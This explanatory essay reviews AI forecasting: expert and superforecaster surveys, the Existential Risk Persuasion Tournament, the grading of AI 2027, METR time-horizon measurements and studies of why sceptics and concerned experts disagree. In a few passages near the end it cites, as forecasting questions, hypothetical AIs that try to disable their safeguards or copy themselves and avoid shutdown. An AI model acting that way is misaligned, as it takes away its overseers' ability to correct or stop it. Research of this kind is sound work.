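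Experts now agree more on which outcome is most likely. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who chose "technology of the century" as the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters moved further, with their most common choice shifting from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" nine months later.

The scale measures how much AI changes the world, not whether the change is good. On a separate question, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect in the United States over the next 20 years.

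The panel's median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 rather than 50%, because the median date assumes that the panelists will agree before 2100.

The institute itself misreported a different question when it launched the panel. It had asked experts to predict how the panel would later vote on the speed of AI progress, but presented their answers as the chance of each speed. An expert who was certain that 30% of panelists would choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even though that expert saw no chance that a majority would choose it. Readers objected, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for correcting the report.

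### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys collect opinions, and forecasts with early deadlines let us check whose opinions were accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters, discussed their estimates in teams, and could win prizes for explanations that others found convincing. Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. The forecasts cited here are medians, and the expert forecasts are those of the AI specialists.

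| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The organizers had also included questions with short deadlines, and in September 2025 the institute published a first check of the forecasts on them, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions were about AI, including three about scores on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), exam knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, which systems from two companies did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

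| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' on each of the four questions and multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. That figure would be right only if the questions were independent, but fast progress raises all four results together. The results are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the fair ratio is much smaller.

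The experts' advantage did not extend to the other subjects, and across all resolved questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants who had forecast the near-term questions well did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. A reader therefore can't use these scores to choose between 0.38% and 3%. But given these scores, a superforecaster whose low estimate relied on slow AI progress should raise it.

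### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, by contrast, initially overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) compared their scenario with events and concluded that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
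| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

They also judged that most of their descriptions were on pace, such as coding agents that save programmers hours while agents for everyday errands have trouble attracting users. Scenario writers rarely publish such a check, but they chose the measures and graded the results themselves. The total also depends on their decision to average over categories of prediction, since averaging over individual predictions gives 75%.

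A slower pace delays the scenario's events but doesn't change them. The scenario has AI advancing from automated programming to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 to 32 months become 32 to 49, or late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 the two raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, which would move the dates to between August 2027 and late 2028.

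All of these predictions are about events before the committee vote that separates the two endings. The "race" and "slowdown" scenarios are identical until that vote, so even a perfect score would not be evidence for one ending over the other. It would also not be evidence about the endings that the scenario leaves out.

### A curve that becomes infinite

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a model of when AI will become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. In 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code and argued that the model's basic structure was hard to justify.

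The model starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that an AI completes with a given rate of success. The team used an 80% success rate and a starting horizon of 15 minutes. In one version, the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. In the other, which received about the same weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for endless doublings is then the sum of a geometric series:

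4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The second curve becomes infinite after 45 months regardless of its starting point. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model still gave a median date of 2035 for the superhuman coder. The team had treated the 10% as exactly known, although it is one of the most important numbers in the model. In support of it, the team suggested that someone who can do week-long tasks needs few extra skills for year-long ones. titotal doubted that this applies to AI, which learns from examples, because people have written far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

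Lifland checked titotal's article for factual errors before it appeared. He disagreed with much of its reasoning, but he accepted some criticisms, agreed to drop one argument and released a revised model in which the 10% was uncertain. He and Kokotajlo have since acknowledged that a graph they shared showed the wrong curve. By their own count, progress up to early 2026 matched the intended curve almost exactly and was 66% as fast as the mistaken one showed.

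Later measurements were higher still. In May 2026 METR put the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Counting from April 2025, the first curve gives about 1.9 hours for that month and the second about 2.4. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime, but so far the forecast has not been too fast. This doesn't answer titotal's objection, because a model can fit the first year well and still be useless for the third. The two curves are only half an hour apart after 13 months, but they differ by a factor of about 155 after 36 months.

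The team has since conceded part of the point. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would, and different assumptions about the shape of the curve lead to vastly different dates. The team added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

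### Dates that moved both ways

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | A company would rather lose its programmers than its AI coders | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: even odds before 2029 |
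| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | The whole team: probably in 2027 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because their milestones differ, but after publication the forecasts clearly moved later, then earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists newly tested models and a faster doubling of the time horizon among the reasons for the April change. This team has been better at updating its forecasts than Tetlock's most committed experts, who hardly changed their views when events surprised them.

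The November change is the largest and has the weakest support. METR had estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice as fast as before, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before, the probability of so large an effect by November was under 4% even in the team's most aggressive model. The team now expects that an AI that would make a company's human researchers unnecessary will arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

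They call METR's estimate the biggest reason for the change, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a range of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. If the speed-up is at the low end of that range, the scenario would no longer look slow.

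### The pace of AI in late 2026

METR's main measure, the time horizon, also shows fast progress. For METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on longer and harder tasks and found that the horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Forecasters who follow AI closely have struggled to keep up with this measure. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year would be 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the Mythos result was already within 20 minutes of that figure. The same experts expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the 80% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would pass eight hours around October 2026.

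The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra also lost confidence in her forecasts within two months. In January 2026 she predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software already felt "much too conservative". That measurement was very uncertain, though, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

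Statisticians have more confidence in the trend in AI time horizons than in any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth that forecasters extrapolate may therefore have been easier to achieve than later growth will be.

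A bigger limitation is that METR mostly measures work that a computer can check. The same update included tasks that require judgment, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

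Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest case that ordinary work differs from METR's tasks. He compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either, and he finds that the gap is growing. Some gap is expected because real projects are messier than METR's tasks, and staff may also give AI only the parts of a job that suit it. But the forecast in *AI 2027* depends on AI doing real research inside a company, so these data are more relevant to it than a test score.

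METR's estimate for Anthropic and Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google may both be right. AI could double the speed of research by doing an enormous number of short tasks while people still choose the direction. Whether research keeps accelerating depends on how soon AI learns to choose the direction well, and there is little record of its performance on such judgment tasks to extrapolate from.

### From speed to endings

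Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist and a sceptic both initially gave fast AI progress a 30% chance, and that the record has raised both estimates to 80%. They disagree about what follows from fast progress.

| | Pessimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if progress is fast | 70% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if progress is slow | 5% | 0.5% |
| Overall chance before the evidence | 24.5% | 0.95% |
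| Overall chance after the evidence | 57% | 1.7% |

Both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them grew from about 24 percentage points to 55. Fast progress is good evidence against the argument that catastrophe won't happen because AI will stay weak. It can't show whether fast progress ends in catastrophe, because none of the results so far are relevant to the first two rows.

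Other near-term evidence could bear on them, such as whether AI systems seek power when people give them the chance, or whether governments act on warnings. It is hard to choose questions whose answers would change people's minds before the outcome is known.

### Questions that would change people's minds

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin et al., 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed to find such questions. An interviewer starts with a distant outcome, such as AI causing human extinction by 2100, and asks an expert which event by 2030 would most change their estimate of its probability. The expert then imagines that the event has happened and names a later event that would most change the new estimate. Repeating this produces a tree of questions, each with a probability that depends on the answers before it. The method uses these probabilities to identify which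 events to watch for, whereas a conditional chain multiplies such probabilities to get a total.

McCaslin and colleagues developed 75 questions from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. The average question resolving by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. This suggests that most questions on forecasting sites are interesting in themselves but hardly affect anyone's view of the risk. However, eight people is a small sample, and people often mispredict their own reactions.

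An example with invented numbers shows how to measure the value of a question. Someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 25% chance that an AI will be caught trying to disable its own safeguards by 2030. That event would raise the estimate to 35%. Its absence must then lower it to 15%, because the two have to average out to the present figure:

0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 15% = 20%

A forecaster who gives a well-calibrated probability p can expect a Brier score of p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 for a 20% forecast. If the answer to a related question has a 25% chance of raising that forecast to 35% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 15%, the expected score after learning the answer is 0.25 × 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 0.153. That is only about 5% better, even though the answer could nearly double the forecast.

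### Sceptics and the concerned

Josh Rosenberg and colleagues used the same idea in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) to study why informed people disagree. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for about eight weeks. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them, and searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer. Neither group had moved far by the end, when the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

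One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that learning the answer to a top question like this would narrow the 20-point gap by about one percentage point.

Arithmetic makes larger effects hard to achieve. Each side's present estimate is the average of the estimates it expects to hold later. If both sides agree on how likely an event is, and the concerned stay more worried than the sceptics whether or not it happens, the average gap afterwards equals the gap now. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides also disagree about how likely the event is, for example if the concerned give it a 40% chance and the sceptics 10%.

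| | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 20 points |
| If the event happens | 35% | 1% | 34 points |
| If it doesn't | 10% | 0.02% | 10 points |

If the event has a 25% chance of happening, halfway between the two sides' estimates, the expected gap is 16 percentage points. Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the concerned group lowering its estimate of the risk if the event doesn't happen. If it does happen, the sceptics' estimate rises eightfold and the gap widens in percentage points, but the ratio between the two sides' estimates falls from about 170:1 to 35:1.

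An early positive finding could settle some questions before the 2030 deadline, and there is still time for surprises. Results so far, such as the mathematics gold and the longer time horizons, mostly concern what AI can do. Rosenberg and colleagues found that short-term disagreements of that kind explained little of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group, who differed more about the longer run and about where the burden of proof lies. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and wanted strong evidence for an exception. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was dangerous unless someone could show it was safe.

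The sceptics and the concerned were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Some of their apparent disagreement about whether AI will go badly was therefore about when, and about which bad outcomes count.
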